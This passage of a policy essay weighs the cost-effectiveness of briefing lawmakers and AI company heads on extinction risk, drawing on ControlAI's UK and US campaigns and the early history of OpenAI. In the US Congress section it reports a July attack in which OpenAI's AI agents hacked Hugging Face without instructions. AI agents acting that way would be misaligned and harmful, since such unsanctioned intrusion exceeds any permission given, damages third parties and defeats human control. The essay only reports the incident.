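| From 10% to 20% | 200 | 390 |
| From 10% to 30% | 60 | 120 |

Congress has 535 members, fewer than an experiment would need in each group to detect a rise from 10% to 15%. Even if all of them took part, the smallest reliably detectable rise would be from 10% to about 18%. A 5-point rise would be too small to detect reliably, yet if briefing all of Congress produced one, it would win over about 27 members, which any campaign would welcome.

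Researchers can get more precise estimates from a small legislature. Kalla and Broockman first sorted representatives into similar groups of three to reduce chance variation, and Camp and colleagues used several bills for each legislator. Using several bills doesn't help much with extinction risk, because a legislator who hears about the risk in connection with one bill will remember it when the next one comes up. Legislators also talk to each other. If a briefed member convinces a colleague in the comparison group, the measured effect will shrink even though the briefing has persuaded more people. Researchers could pool several national parliaments, but this would mix politicians who have very different powers over AI.

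Even this is impossible with heads of government. If someone could brief a random half of the leaders of the 193 United Nations member states, the smallest improvement the experiment could reliably detect would be from 10% to about 25%, and most of those leaders have little say over the most advanced AI. The donor has one particular leader in mind, so there is no comparison group, and the envoy can't try again with that leader as if the first meeting hadn't happened.

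Failures are nearly as hard to interpret. If ten leaders hear the argument and none acts, a 10% chance of success for each is still plausible, because ten independent failures in a row would happen about 35% of the time. Even a 26% chance would produce ten failures one time in twenty. For the chain to hold, the donor must distinguish a 6% chance (20% for persuasion times 30% for action) from a chance of 1% or less. To do that by counting how many leaders act, she would need well over a hundred similar leaders.

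### What carries over to AI

The findings on access probably carry over best, because busy officials have to ration their time whatever the subject. An envoy will do better by having a personal connection or bringing people whose support the official wants. The evidence that officials listen to their own staff is weaker, but it is consistent with the finding that a lobbyist's expertise does little. Together, these findings suggest that briefing an adviser the leader already trusts is better than sending an impressive stranger.

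The evidence is less clear on whether a new subject makes persuasion easier. Many officials have no settled position on extinction risk, and AI policy is at the early stage where Camp and colleagues think lobbying might work better. However, the Brazilian officials gave more weight to large studies, and an envoy has no trial of any size to show a president. The best available evidence is arguments, expert opinion and tests of AI systems, and none of the experiments measured how leaders respond to that kind of evidence.

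The high stakes are a greater difficulty. A mayor could adopt reminder letters without fighting anyone, whereas a leader who slows down AI has to confront a rich industry and may fear that a rival country will get ahead. If the mayors' 10-point effect applied to the donor's leader, the price of the approach would fall from $167 million to $50 million per basis point. (An experimental effect is already counterfactual, so one shouldn't multiply it by the counterfactual share.) If a conversation raised the chance of action by only 1 point, the price would be $500 million. The mayors' figure would be hard to justify for a request as demanding as a slowdown, and 1 point is easier to defend.

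None of these studies provides evidence about *q*, the chance that the leader's action lowers the risk. The researchers knew what the client would consider a good response, and the worst an official could do was ignore the request or vote against it. If a president responded to a briefing by joining the AI race, the briefing would still count as a success in an experiment that measured only whether he took the subject seriously.

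## Results of briefing lawmakers on extinction risk

The experiments on officials dealt with taxes, veterans and student aid. ControlAI has been briefing lawmakers on extinction risk since late 2024, and it publishes figures on the briefings. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show what the briefings caused, but they do show how far the effort has progressed from meetings toward legislation.

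### How ControlAI briefs a lawmaker

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes how she approached and briefed parliamentarians as a ControlAI adviser in the UK. She first looked for those who were already interested in AI. This was slow, so she started writing to people she had no connection with, and kept writing if they didn't answer. She reports that nobody got angry and some thanked her. Those who agreed to meet got a 45-minute briefing, usually from two people.

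García Martínez opened with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and handed over the list of signatories, which includes Nobel laureates and the heads of the leading AI companies. An unknown adviser who opened by asserting the risk herself would have had to prove it on the spot. She then explained that the signatories worry because engineers train an AI system on data, rather than writing it line by line like ordinary software, and can't see from the result how it works. She also brought polls and press articles, and pointed out that makers of drugs, aircraft and bridges have to prove that their products are safe. At the end she asked the lawmaker to support ControlAI's own statement in public and to suggest a colleague who might be interested.

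She estimated that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot. One staff member said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous.

ControlAI judges its briefings by what parliamentarians do afterwards, because they are too polite to say that a briefing wasted their time. It counts signatures first, then public declarations about extinction risk or superintelligence, and it also works towards debates, amendments and bills. ControlAI compares this to a company's sales funnel and claims that with such clear numbers, staff can't fool themselves about their progress. Staff can be sure how many signatures they have, but that number can rise without any change in the risk. A new employee told to raise it would sensibly start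 with the lawmakers who are easiest to persuade, and these may have little power over AI.

### Signatures

By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About one in three signed the statement. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatories, according to a comparison of campaigns that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. About three full-time advisers had done the UK work, starting with no contacts in parliament.

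| Country | Advisers | Briefings | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 16 months to May 2026 | about 3 | more than 160 meetings | 125 signatures, two debates in the Lords, one amendment |
| Canada, about 9 months | 1 | 100 lawmakers | several parliamentary hearings |
| United States, about 9 months | about 1.2 | 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices | advice on a bill |

In a LessWrong update posted as Andrea (2026), ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, put the total at 279 lawmakers in March, including some in Germany. The Canadian result is striking because the one adviser there had never worked in policy. However, three of the witnesses at the hearings were ControlAI staff.

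ControlAI reports a UK conversion rate of 48.5% among people who didn't already support the campaign when their meeting began. If all 160 meetings were with such people, they produced about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so people signed without a briefing or before it started. If 23 of the first 70 lawmakers signed, about 55 of the next 90 (61%) did. The rate may have risen because the advisers improved or because the names already on the list reassured people, or some of the first 70 may have signed later. There is no sign that ControlAI was running out of willing lawmakers.

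These rates cover only people who agreed to a meeting. Miotti says that ControlAI approached every UK lawmaker. By lgonza's count, the 125 signatories are 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which implies about 1,400 in total, so at most about 11% had a meeting. Lawmakers who give 45 minutes to an unknown group are probably more open to its argument than those who ignore five emails.

A signature also commits a lawmaker to less than one might expect. The statement notes that eminent people have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but signatories don't have to say they expect extinction themselves. It does say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It then asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems and doesn't mention a ban, so a member of the governing party could sign without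 opposing party policy. Still, lawmakers have signed it, although people told ControlAI when it started that no lawmaker would ever support wording this strong.

In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That is fewer than the 93 members of the two houses who had signed the milder statement by May, though that statement had been collecting names for well over a year.

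### From speeches to law

ControlAI had counted 21 public declarations in the UK when it published its 2026 budget plan. A declaration counts only if ControlAI has briefed the speaker and the speaker refers explicitly to extinction or to preventing superintelligence. Some of the speakers might have raised the subject anyway, but hardly any legislator anywhere had done so when ControlAI began, so it is reasonable to give the briefings much of the credit.

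The amendment, known as NC12, was the furthest the briefings had got by the spring. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's help, and he and other MPs proposed it in March 2026 as an addition to a cyber security bill. It would have allowed the government, but not obliged it, to give a minister the power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Regulations "may confer" that power, according to the text in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*. The Commons finished with the bill on 16 June. MPs voted on three other amendments and rejected them all, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They never voted on NC12, which seems to have lapsed, and the bill went on to the Lords.

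On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence in the UK and commit the government to seeking an international ban. The government said the bill was not the right approach, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. MPs were due to debate it on 13 November. The UK didn't yet have the milder regulation in ControlAI's statement either. When peers asked about AI legislation in July, the minister pointed to a bill on regulation for economic growth and to the government's AI Security Institute, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

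| Step | Record in the UK | Evidence that one led to the other |
|---|---|---|
| From briefing to signature | About half of those briefed | Good for the signature itself, weak for any change of belief |
| From briefing to public declaration | 21 declarations | Plausible, but without a comparison group |
| From declarations to law | No law | None |
| From law to lower risk | Nothing to observe yet | None |

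Ministers make the decisions that matter most here, and ControlAI has hardly met any. From October 2024 to December 2025 official records show at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the department in charge of technology the count was 314 to none. The comparison's authors warn that they are setting the industry's meetings with ministers against ControlAI's meetings with ordinary members of parliament. Many of the 530 were presumably about investment, and a meeting isn't proof of influence. But ControlAI's own plan says that the executive branch would have to negotiate a ban, so the shortage of meetings with ministers matters even if the industry's meetings achieved nothing. (ControlAI did brief the prime minister's office.)

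### The comparison with eight other campaigns

The comparison concludes that ControlAI ran one of the fastest and most resource-efficient campaigns of its kind in recent British politics, and that giving it more money is probably among the most cost-effective ways to lower extinction risk from AI. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. Much of the data came from ControlAI, which could comment on a draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism.

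They chose the eight campaigns for variety, and describe all of them as well known and relatively successful. This makes ControlAI's speed more impressive, since the comparison is with campaigns that did well. But a set of successes can't show how often a campaign with many signatures fails to change the law, which a donor needs to know.

Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from 1,152 local councillors in two months, so two of the eight campaigns don't count national lawmakers. For the other six, the published figures can be used to estimate supporters gained per year and per full-time worker on parliamentary outreach.

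| Campaign | Supporters counted | Per year | Per outreach worker per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all UK legislatures | 125 | 94 | 31 |
| ControlAI, Commons and Lords only | 93 | 70 | 23 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 45 | 22 to 45 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 87 | 17 to 29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 118 | 6 to 12 |
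| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate targets | about 50 | 17 | 8 to 33 |
| Conservative Environment Network, at its peak | more than 130 | 9 | 2 to 3 |
| Results UK, on global poverty | more than 375 | 9 | 1 to 2 |

ControlAI does well, but whether it was quicker with fewer resources depends on what is counted. The lawmakers backing Zero Hour all sit in the Commons or the Lords. When only members of those two houses are counted, Zero Hour did at least about as well per outreach worker as ControlAI, though it also had help from 75,000 registered supporters. The People's Pledge signed up 87 MPs in a year, while ControlAI signed up about 46 in sixteen months, or about 35 a year.

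The supporters also agreed to very different things. For the Big Ask, MPs signed a parliamentary motion, which requires almost nothing of them. Results UK's supporters joined a discussion group, and Zero Hour's backed a specific bill. The comparison rates ControlAI's request as "high", like Zero Hour's, although the statement calls only for regulation that the government had already promised.

It also treats the novelty of extinction risk as a handicap, because the other campaigns began with a public that knew their subject. That is a fair point about getting a meeting, but novelty can also help in getting a signature, since no party has told its lawmakers what to think and no group of voters will punish them for signing.

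The Big Ask's bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after the campaign launched and became law as the Climate Change Act in 2008. The People's Pledge contributed to Britain's referendum on leaving the EU, which lgonza calls a much bigger success than anything ControlAI has achieved so far. Both campaigns had more public support than ControlAI has.

### Congress in September 2026

By June 2026 ControlAI had given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, and had helped people send 195,000 messages to elected officials. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had written safety rules. ControlAI had advised on the bill. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi* says that the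 bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and that in July members of both parties had sponsored a narrower bill requiring companies to keep the ability to switch off their systems.

In its plan, ControlAI predicts that extinction risk will stay nonpartisan because it threatens everyone. The reaction to Sanders's bill is an early sign that it may not. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) presents the ban as a socialist import from Britain and repeats a claim that ControlAI drafted the American bill in London. The TIME report it quotes says only that the group "consulted on" the bill. One hostile article proves little, but opponents can easily use a foreign group's help against a bill, and Sanders is a divisive sponsor for Republicans. Miotti says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI had shared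 a draft bill with offices on both sides.

Sanders also planned a closed briefing in mid-September for lawmakers of both parties. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Cotra had helped investigate a July attack in which a large group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, without instructions from anyone. The lawmakers at the briefing could question Hinton in person, whereas ControlAI's advisers have to rely on his authority by showing his name on a list.

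The hour-long briefing with Hinton may have strengthened some of Congress's efforts on AI, but it didn't start them. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were already negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. People who knew about the talks said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned of extinction. Senator Josh Hawley was already investigating OpenAI over the July attack, and House Democrats were preparing for a special committee on AI in case they won back the chamber.

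News seems to have influenced these senators more than any meeting did. The earlier briefings still had some use. When Coxon resigned, ControlAI had draft laws ready in two countries and knew whom to call.

### Whether awareness is the bottleneck

ControlAI believes the main obstacle to a ban is that decision-makers don't know about the risk. Most of the lawmakers it met had never heard the risk explained and did not know of the 2023 statement. The high conversion rate fits this view, because 45 minutes with a junior adviser would rarely change the minds of lawmakers who had already weighed the argument and rejected it.

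Knowing about the risk does not always lead people to act on it. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's minister for science and technology, told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and had to be avoided at all costs. When addressing lawmakers, García Martínez quotes this speech as evidence that the danger is real, but the regulation promised in the UK still did not arrive. The heads of AI companies who signed the 2023 statement also knew about the risk and continued to develop AI.

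ControlAI argues in its plan that awareness must spread throughout society and must be specifically about extinction, because governments will otherwise settle for half-measures. Miotti adds that only deep awareness will make countries accept the sacrifices involved. This may well be true, since one worried minister can't overrule a cabinet. But if every failure to act is taken as evidence that awareness wasn't yet deep or wide enough, it is hard to say what would count against the theory.

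The opposing argument is that more persuasion has little value. One version is that the researchers who care about the question have already made up their minds. This is doubtful, since they keep revising their views as AI systems change, and it doesn't apply to lawmakers who have never heard the argument. A stronger version is that lawmakers can be persuaded but won't then do anything that requires sacrifice. Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* includes the view that, judging by history, nothing will happen until AI starts killing people.

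Both sides could be partly right, because the share of lawmakers who act depends on awareness multiplied by willingness. Suppose 15% of lawmakers understand the argument and 2% of those would take a political risk over it, so that 0.3% of all lawmakers act. Raising awareness to 60% would increase that share to 1.2%, while raising willingness to 20% instead would increase it to 3%. ControlAI has shown that it can raise awareness cheaply. There is much less evidence that anyone can raise willingness, apart from what happened after the July attack and Coxon's resignation.

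ControlAI also argues that it will have few opponents because almost nobody wants to die. But a minister who doesn't want to die may still reasonably oppose a ban if he puts the risk at 1% and expects AI to cure diseases and protect the country. Telling him that experts are worried is not enough to change his mind if he has already taken their worry into account.

An inexpensive experiment could test part of this. ControlAI could take the next 160 lawmakers who agree to a meeting, brief a random half immediately and the rest six months later, and compare how many in each group make public declarations before the second half is briefed. By the same standards used for the experiments on officials, this could reliably detect a rise from 1% to about 12% in the share who make declarations. The 21 declarations from about 160 meetings suggest an effect of roughly that size, if each came from a different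 person. The delay would be a minor drawback, since three advisers can't see everyone at once anyway.

### What $50 million would buy

ControlAI's estimate of a 10% chance of a ban assumes a budget of $50 million a year, and much of what its plan says this money could do is believable. Eighteen advisers could offer every member of Congress a meeting within six months, since each adviser would have only about 30 members to see. About $16 million of advertising could reach a tenth of American adults about 30 times each.

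These results are still far from a ban. The plan requires extinction risk to become a top-ten political issue in several major countries, which is much more than a tenth of adults remembering an advertisement. The plan would also match ControlAI's current UK effort in every other G7 country. In the UK, that effort has so far produced signatures, debates and a government that opposes the ban. If the results were the same in all seven countries, none of their governments would have agreed to a ban. To get to 10%, the larger campaign has to achieve something that the smaller one has not achieved anywhere, and the record can't show how likely that is.

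Going from 10% to 30% means raising the budget from $50 million to $500 million a year. Each extra percentage point therefore costs $22.5 million a year, compared with $5 million for each of the first ten and an average of about $16.7 million across all 30. ControlAI calls the $50 million figure very rough and says it could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million, which would put each of the first ten points at $3 million to $8 million a year.

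The price per basis point depends on how much risk a ban would remove. The table keeps the earlier illustrative assumptions that the campaign lasts three years and half of its chance of success is counterfactual. The last column uses 1% instead of ControlAI's 10%.

| Risk that a ban would remove | First $50 million a year | Next $450 million a year | First $50 million a year, with a 1% chance of a ban |
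|---|---|---|---|
| 20 basis points | $150 million | $675 million | $1.5 billion |
| 50 basis points | $60 million | $270 million | $600 million |
| 200 basis points | $15 million | $68 million | $150 million |
| 800 basis points | $4 million | $17 million | $38 million |

The top row assumes a weak ban that reduces risk no more than one leader's helpful act in the earlier example. The bottom row assumes a ban that removes the whole gap between forecasts for rapid and slow AI progress, which is generous. The price in the most expensive cell is 400 times the price in the cheapest. If ControlAI's 10% is right, the early spending reduces risk at a lower price than the illustrative research grant ($53 million per basis point) as long as a ban would remove at least 57 basis points. For the later spending, a ban would have to remove at least 255 basis points. If the chance is 1%, the threshold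 is 566 basis points even for the early spending.

If a ban had a 20% chance of doing equal harm instead of good, for example by moving the work to a secret project in a country that hadn't joined, every price in the table would rise by two thirds.

The same arithmetic gives a lower bar for what ControlAI has already done. Suppose its UK campaign cost $2.4 million, enough to pay twelve people $150,000 a year each for 16 months. (This figure is illustrative, and probably too high for the UK alone, since some of the staff also worked on other things.) If a ban would remove 200 basis points of risk, the campaign matched the research grant's cost per basis point if it raised the chance of a ban by one in 4,400. An increase that small seems plausible given 125 signatories, two debates and a bill. But the campaign could have produced the same signatures, debates and bill while raising the chance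 by only one in 44,000, in which case each basis point cost about $530 million.

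## Technology leaders who took AI risk seriously

The head of an AI company can slow AI by giving an order, without having to win a vote as lawmakers do, so a donor might spend her $2 million on reaching company heads instead of politicians. Several company heads accepted the argument about extinction long ago, and their emails, their public statements and a court case provide a good record of what they did next.

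### Elon Musk

Elon Musk read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book argues that people might be unable to control a machine far more intelligent than themselves, and that it could destroy them. Max Tegmark then asked Musk to fund the new Future of Life Institute, which works on such dangers, and Musk gave $10 million.

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk to propose a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit holding the technology for the world. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

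Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, wanted Musk as an ally. In 2015 he let Musk host a secret meeting on AI safety, partly to bind potential rivals to DeepMind's plans. Musk listened to the presentations and then helped found a rival. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the lab won. He had started out worried about the danger of AI in general, but he acted on a worry about Hassabis controlling it.

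OpenAI launched in December 2015. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. He also offered to call wavering recruits. Fortune (2024) reports that, by OpenAI's account, Musk gave under $45 million, while everyone else together gave over $90 million.

Three weeks after OpenAI launched, an acquaintance whose name is redacted in the published emails warned Musk that giving AI software away might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the warning to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, replied that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything helped with recruitment in the meantime. Musk agreed five minutes later.

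By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders wanted far more computing power than donations seemed likely to buy. Musk agreed that a non-profit might no longer be the right structure, according to a text message from Greg Brockman. Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares in a new company and initial control of it, though he expected his influence to shrink to a quarter of the board. Sutskever and Brockman replied that he could end up with absolute control over an AI more capable than people. They wrote that OpenAI existed partly to prevent a dictatorship by Hassabis, so it made no sense to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. Musk ended the talks within minutes and left the board in February 2018.

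That December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering compared with Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. They did change, and by May 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). A founder with inside information can be this wrong about his own laboratory, so an outsider's estimate of the effects of persuading a powerful person should have a very wide range.

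Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission. In May 2026 the jury decided that he had sued too late and never considered whether his accusations were true, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). OpenAI's lead lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The verdict doesn't settle what Musk wanted, but the emails suggest that he sincerely feared one person controlling AI and also wanted to control it himself.

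Musk told Joe Rogan that he had met President Obama solely to talk about the danger of AI, and had also warned Congress and a meeting of all 50 state governors, but "Nobody listened". In *Musk's non-missing mood*, Muehlhauser (2021) sees signs that Musk was sincere. Many AI researchers had told Muehlhauser and his colleagues that AI might well destroy civilisation, often without seeming upset. Musk, by contrast, looked dejected, and had founded a company that connects brains to computers in the hope of averting the catastrophe. Muehlhauser is probably right about Musk's sincerity, but by Musk's own account, his exceptional access to politicians achieved nothing.

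In 2023 Musk signed a public letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. In October 2024, when xAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20% (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*).

Someone who worries about AI risk can build AI without contradicting himself if he thinks his laboratory will be safer than the others. Suppose, for illustration, that xAI has a 10% chance of building superintelligence first, and that its AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 15% for the other laboratories' AI. xAI's safer methods then reduce the overall risk by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 percentage points. But an extra competitor also makes every laboratory hurry, and if that raises each one's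 risk by more than 0.5 percentage points, xAI does net harm.

Musk's goals may also differ from the donor's. He said in an interview that people are unlikely to be in charge of AI once they have only 1% of all intelligence. He wants consciousness and intelligence to spread, with humans "along for the ride".

Persuading Musk arguably lowered the risk. He gave $10 million when very few people worked on AI safety. OpenAI gave Google a serious competitor, which made it harder for one company to control the technology. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to success first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Tegmark, who had asked Musk for the gift, described OpenAI's creation as a good sign in his 2017 book.

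The argument that founding OpenAI raised the risk begins with its first day, when it and DeepMind were already bidding for the same researchers. In its charter, OpenAI promised to help a rival but also said it had to be at the cutting edge, because safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI. Musk had wanted to keep DeepMind from winning the race, which now includes at least four laboratories.

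Some of this would have happened without Musk. More than one company was always likely to pursue superintelligence, Altman already had the idea for OpenAI, and other donors gave at least twice as much as Musk. Still, Sutskever and Brockman believed the non-profit had succeeded because both Musk and Altman were in it.

On a rough calculation, Musk's role in founding OpenAI may have changed extinction risk more than his $10 million gift did. At Sempere's median estimate of $27 million per basis point, the gift removed about 0.4 basis points of risk, or 4 if early money was ten times as effective. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's founding changed the risk by 100 basis points, that there was an 80% chance of a similar laboratory appearing anyway, and that there was a 50% chance Altman would have founded OpenAI without Musk. Musk's share is then 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 basis points, which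 is larger than either estimate for the gift but could be an increase or a reduction in risk. Under these assumptions, a fundraiser who recorded only the donation as the result of persuading Musk would have left out most of the effect.

### Open Philanthropy's board seat

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose staff already worried about AI risk, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from influencing OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, rather than from the work the grant would fund.

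That September Shivon Zilis, who worked with both Musk and OpenAI, told Musk that Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit company. Karnofsky may have offered more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman suggested $100 million, but Karnofsky had not firmly committed. OpenAI stayed a non-profit for the time being, though the quarrel with Musk is enough to explain that without Karnofsky's possible offer. In March 2019 it created a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. Karnofsky was then one of eight directors of the non-profit that controlled the company.

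At $27 million per basis point, $30 million spent on safety research would have removed about 1.1 basis points of risk. If the board faced one decision worth 20 basis points (an illustrative figure), the seat needed at least a 5.6% chance of changing that decision to reduce risk as much as the research, which seems a low threshold for one vote in eight.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. The board faced its largest test in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

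Defenders of the grant can point to the rules that OpenAI adopted in 2019, when an outsider who cared about safety was on the board. Those rules kept the non-profit in control, capped investors' returns, and allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake. Critics can reply that OpenAI received roughly a fifth of its donated money from Open Philanthropy, and that Open Philanthropy's approval made the laboratory more attractive to people who cared about safety. The events of 2023 support the critics on the value of a board seat, since directors have little real power if the staff and investors can take the business elsewhere.

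It is harder to say what would have happened without the grant. OpenAI had rich backers and could probably have found the $10 million a year elsewhere. If so, the grant did little to speed OpenAI up, but it also gave Open Philanthropy little bargaining power.

### Demis Hassabis and the moratorium

Hassabis didn't need to be persuaded that AI was dangerous, since he met his co-founder Shane Legg at a lecture on AI safety. After Google bought DeepMind, he negotiated for safeguards that would work even if the two sides didn't trust each other. He told his biographer that he gave up because a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He thought a charter would be no better, because people would set its limits years in advance and get them wrong. He decided to earn Google's trust instead, so that he would be involved in the decisions when a safety problem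 arose.

When the letter asking for a six-month pause appeared in March 2023, Hassabis refused to sign it, as did Altman and Amodei. He gave several reasons:

- Six months was too short to help.
- Only the people who signed would stop, whereas a pause needs the whole world, including China.
- Nobody had said who would monitor it.
- A long pause could make things worse. During a ten-year moratorium chips would keep improving, and afterwards a programming prodigy in his parents' garage could have the power of a data centre. A few leading laboratories whose heads know each other would have given way to "random actors".

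The last argument depends on how fast computing power for a given price grows. If it doubles every two years (an illustrative rate), it grows 32-fold in ten years. A home computer would need more than 13 doublings, or about 27 years, to match a data centre with 10,000 similar chips. AI companies also pay for much of the progress in chips, so a moratorium would probably slow that progress, and governments could limit chips as part of the agreement. His objection is a good one against a pause that covers only AI training, but much weaker against a broader ban.

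The point about signatories is also less persuasive coming from him. If Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had all signed and kept their word, three of the leading laboratories would have stopped. Each could reasonably say that stopping alone was useless, so none of them stopped.

In May 2023 Hassabis did sign the one-sentence statement that ControlAI's advisers now show to lawmakers. He wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk. His choices may have lowered the risk by preserving his influence inside Google and helping to make extinction a respectable subject. If he had signed the pause letter by himself, Google might have overruled him. But DeepMind kept building more powerful AI, and its progress frightened Musk and Altman into starting OpenAI.

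Yudkowsky also refused to sign the pause letter, because he thought it far too weak and wanted governments to shut down the data centres. A person's refusal to sign is therefore little evidence of what they believe. Others can also use a statement to support policies it didn't propose, as Bernie Sanders did when he later quoted the letter in support of a moratorium on building data centres.

### A letter asking founders to quit

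In an open letter on LessWrong, a writer asks Anthropic's founders to leave the race even if nobody else does. The writer estimated how the possible outcomes by 2030 looked to the head of an AI laboratory in October 2025.

| Outcome by 2030 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligence | | 25% |
| Human extinction | 25% × 30% | 7.5% |
| The winner becomes permanent world dictator | 25% × 40% | 10% |
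| The reader is that dictator | 25% × 40% × 33% | 3.3% |
| Somebody else is | the remainder | 6.7% |

Since 7.5% and 6.7% are both greater than 3.3%, the author concludes that the race is a bad deal for the reader. The author calls the figures guesswork, urges the founders to substitute their own, and warns that the people around them are probably a terrible guide to this decision.

A commenter found the main weakness in the argument. If a founder quits, his chance of becoming dictator falls from 3.3% to zero, but it isn't clear why the chance of extinction should fall. The author counts the total risk instead of the part that his quitting would remove. On the author's figures, the extinction risk is 25% × 30% = 7.5%. If Anthropic's exit cut the chance of superintelligence by 2030 from 25% to 24%, the risk would fall to 24% × 30% = 7.2%. But if a less careful company also took Anthropic's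 place and raised the chance of extinction given superintelligence from 30% to 32%, the risk would be 24% × 32% = 7.68%. The risk would stay at 7.5% if that chance rose to 31.25%.

The author replied that someone who left could do a great deal, such as working full-time to convince everyone he knows or running for office to seek a pause. That may be right, although the author admits that the letter contains no detailed plan. The table also omits the outcome in which superintelligence leads to neither extinction nor dictatorship. If it leads to extinction 30% of the time and to dictatorship 40% of the time, it leads to neither the other 30% of the time, which is another 7.5%. A founder who hopes to cure diseases and does not want to rule the world is presumably working for that outcome, and the letter gives him little reason to think he is wrong about its value.

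### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had been there for four months and gave up shares that would have begun to vest two months later, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. His job had been to make models more capable, so his departure did not reduce Anthropic's safety work. He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared that it would as the pressure grew. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to make superintelligence safe, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

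That weekend Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a call to slow down. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* presents Coxon's post as the cause, but Amodei writes that he had become convinced over the previous few months, and for two other reasons. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* identifies these as AI's growing role in building its successors and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

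If the resignation could only have made the essay more likely, the chance that the essay would not have appeared that week without it is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁

where *p*₁ is the probability of the essay that week given the resignation and *p*₀ the probability without it. If these were 30% and 5%, the chance that the resignation made the difference is 83%. If Amodei had nearly finished the essay, so that they were 70% and 60%, it is only 14%. These figures are illustrative, and only people inside Anthropic could know which pair is closer. An essay with a three-part plan and a commitment from the company suggests some preparation.

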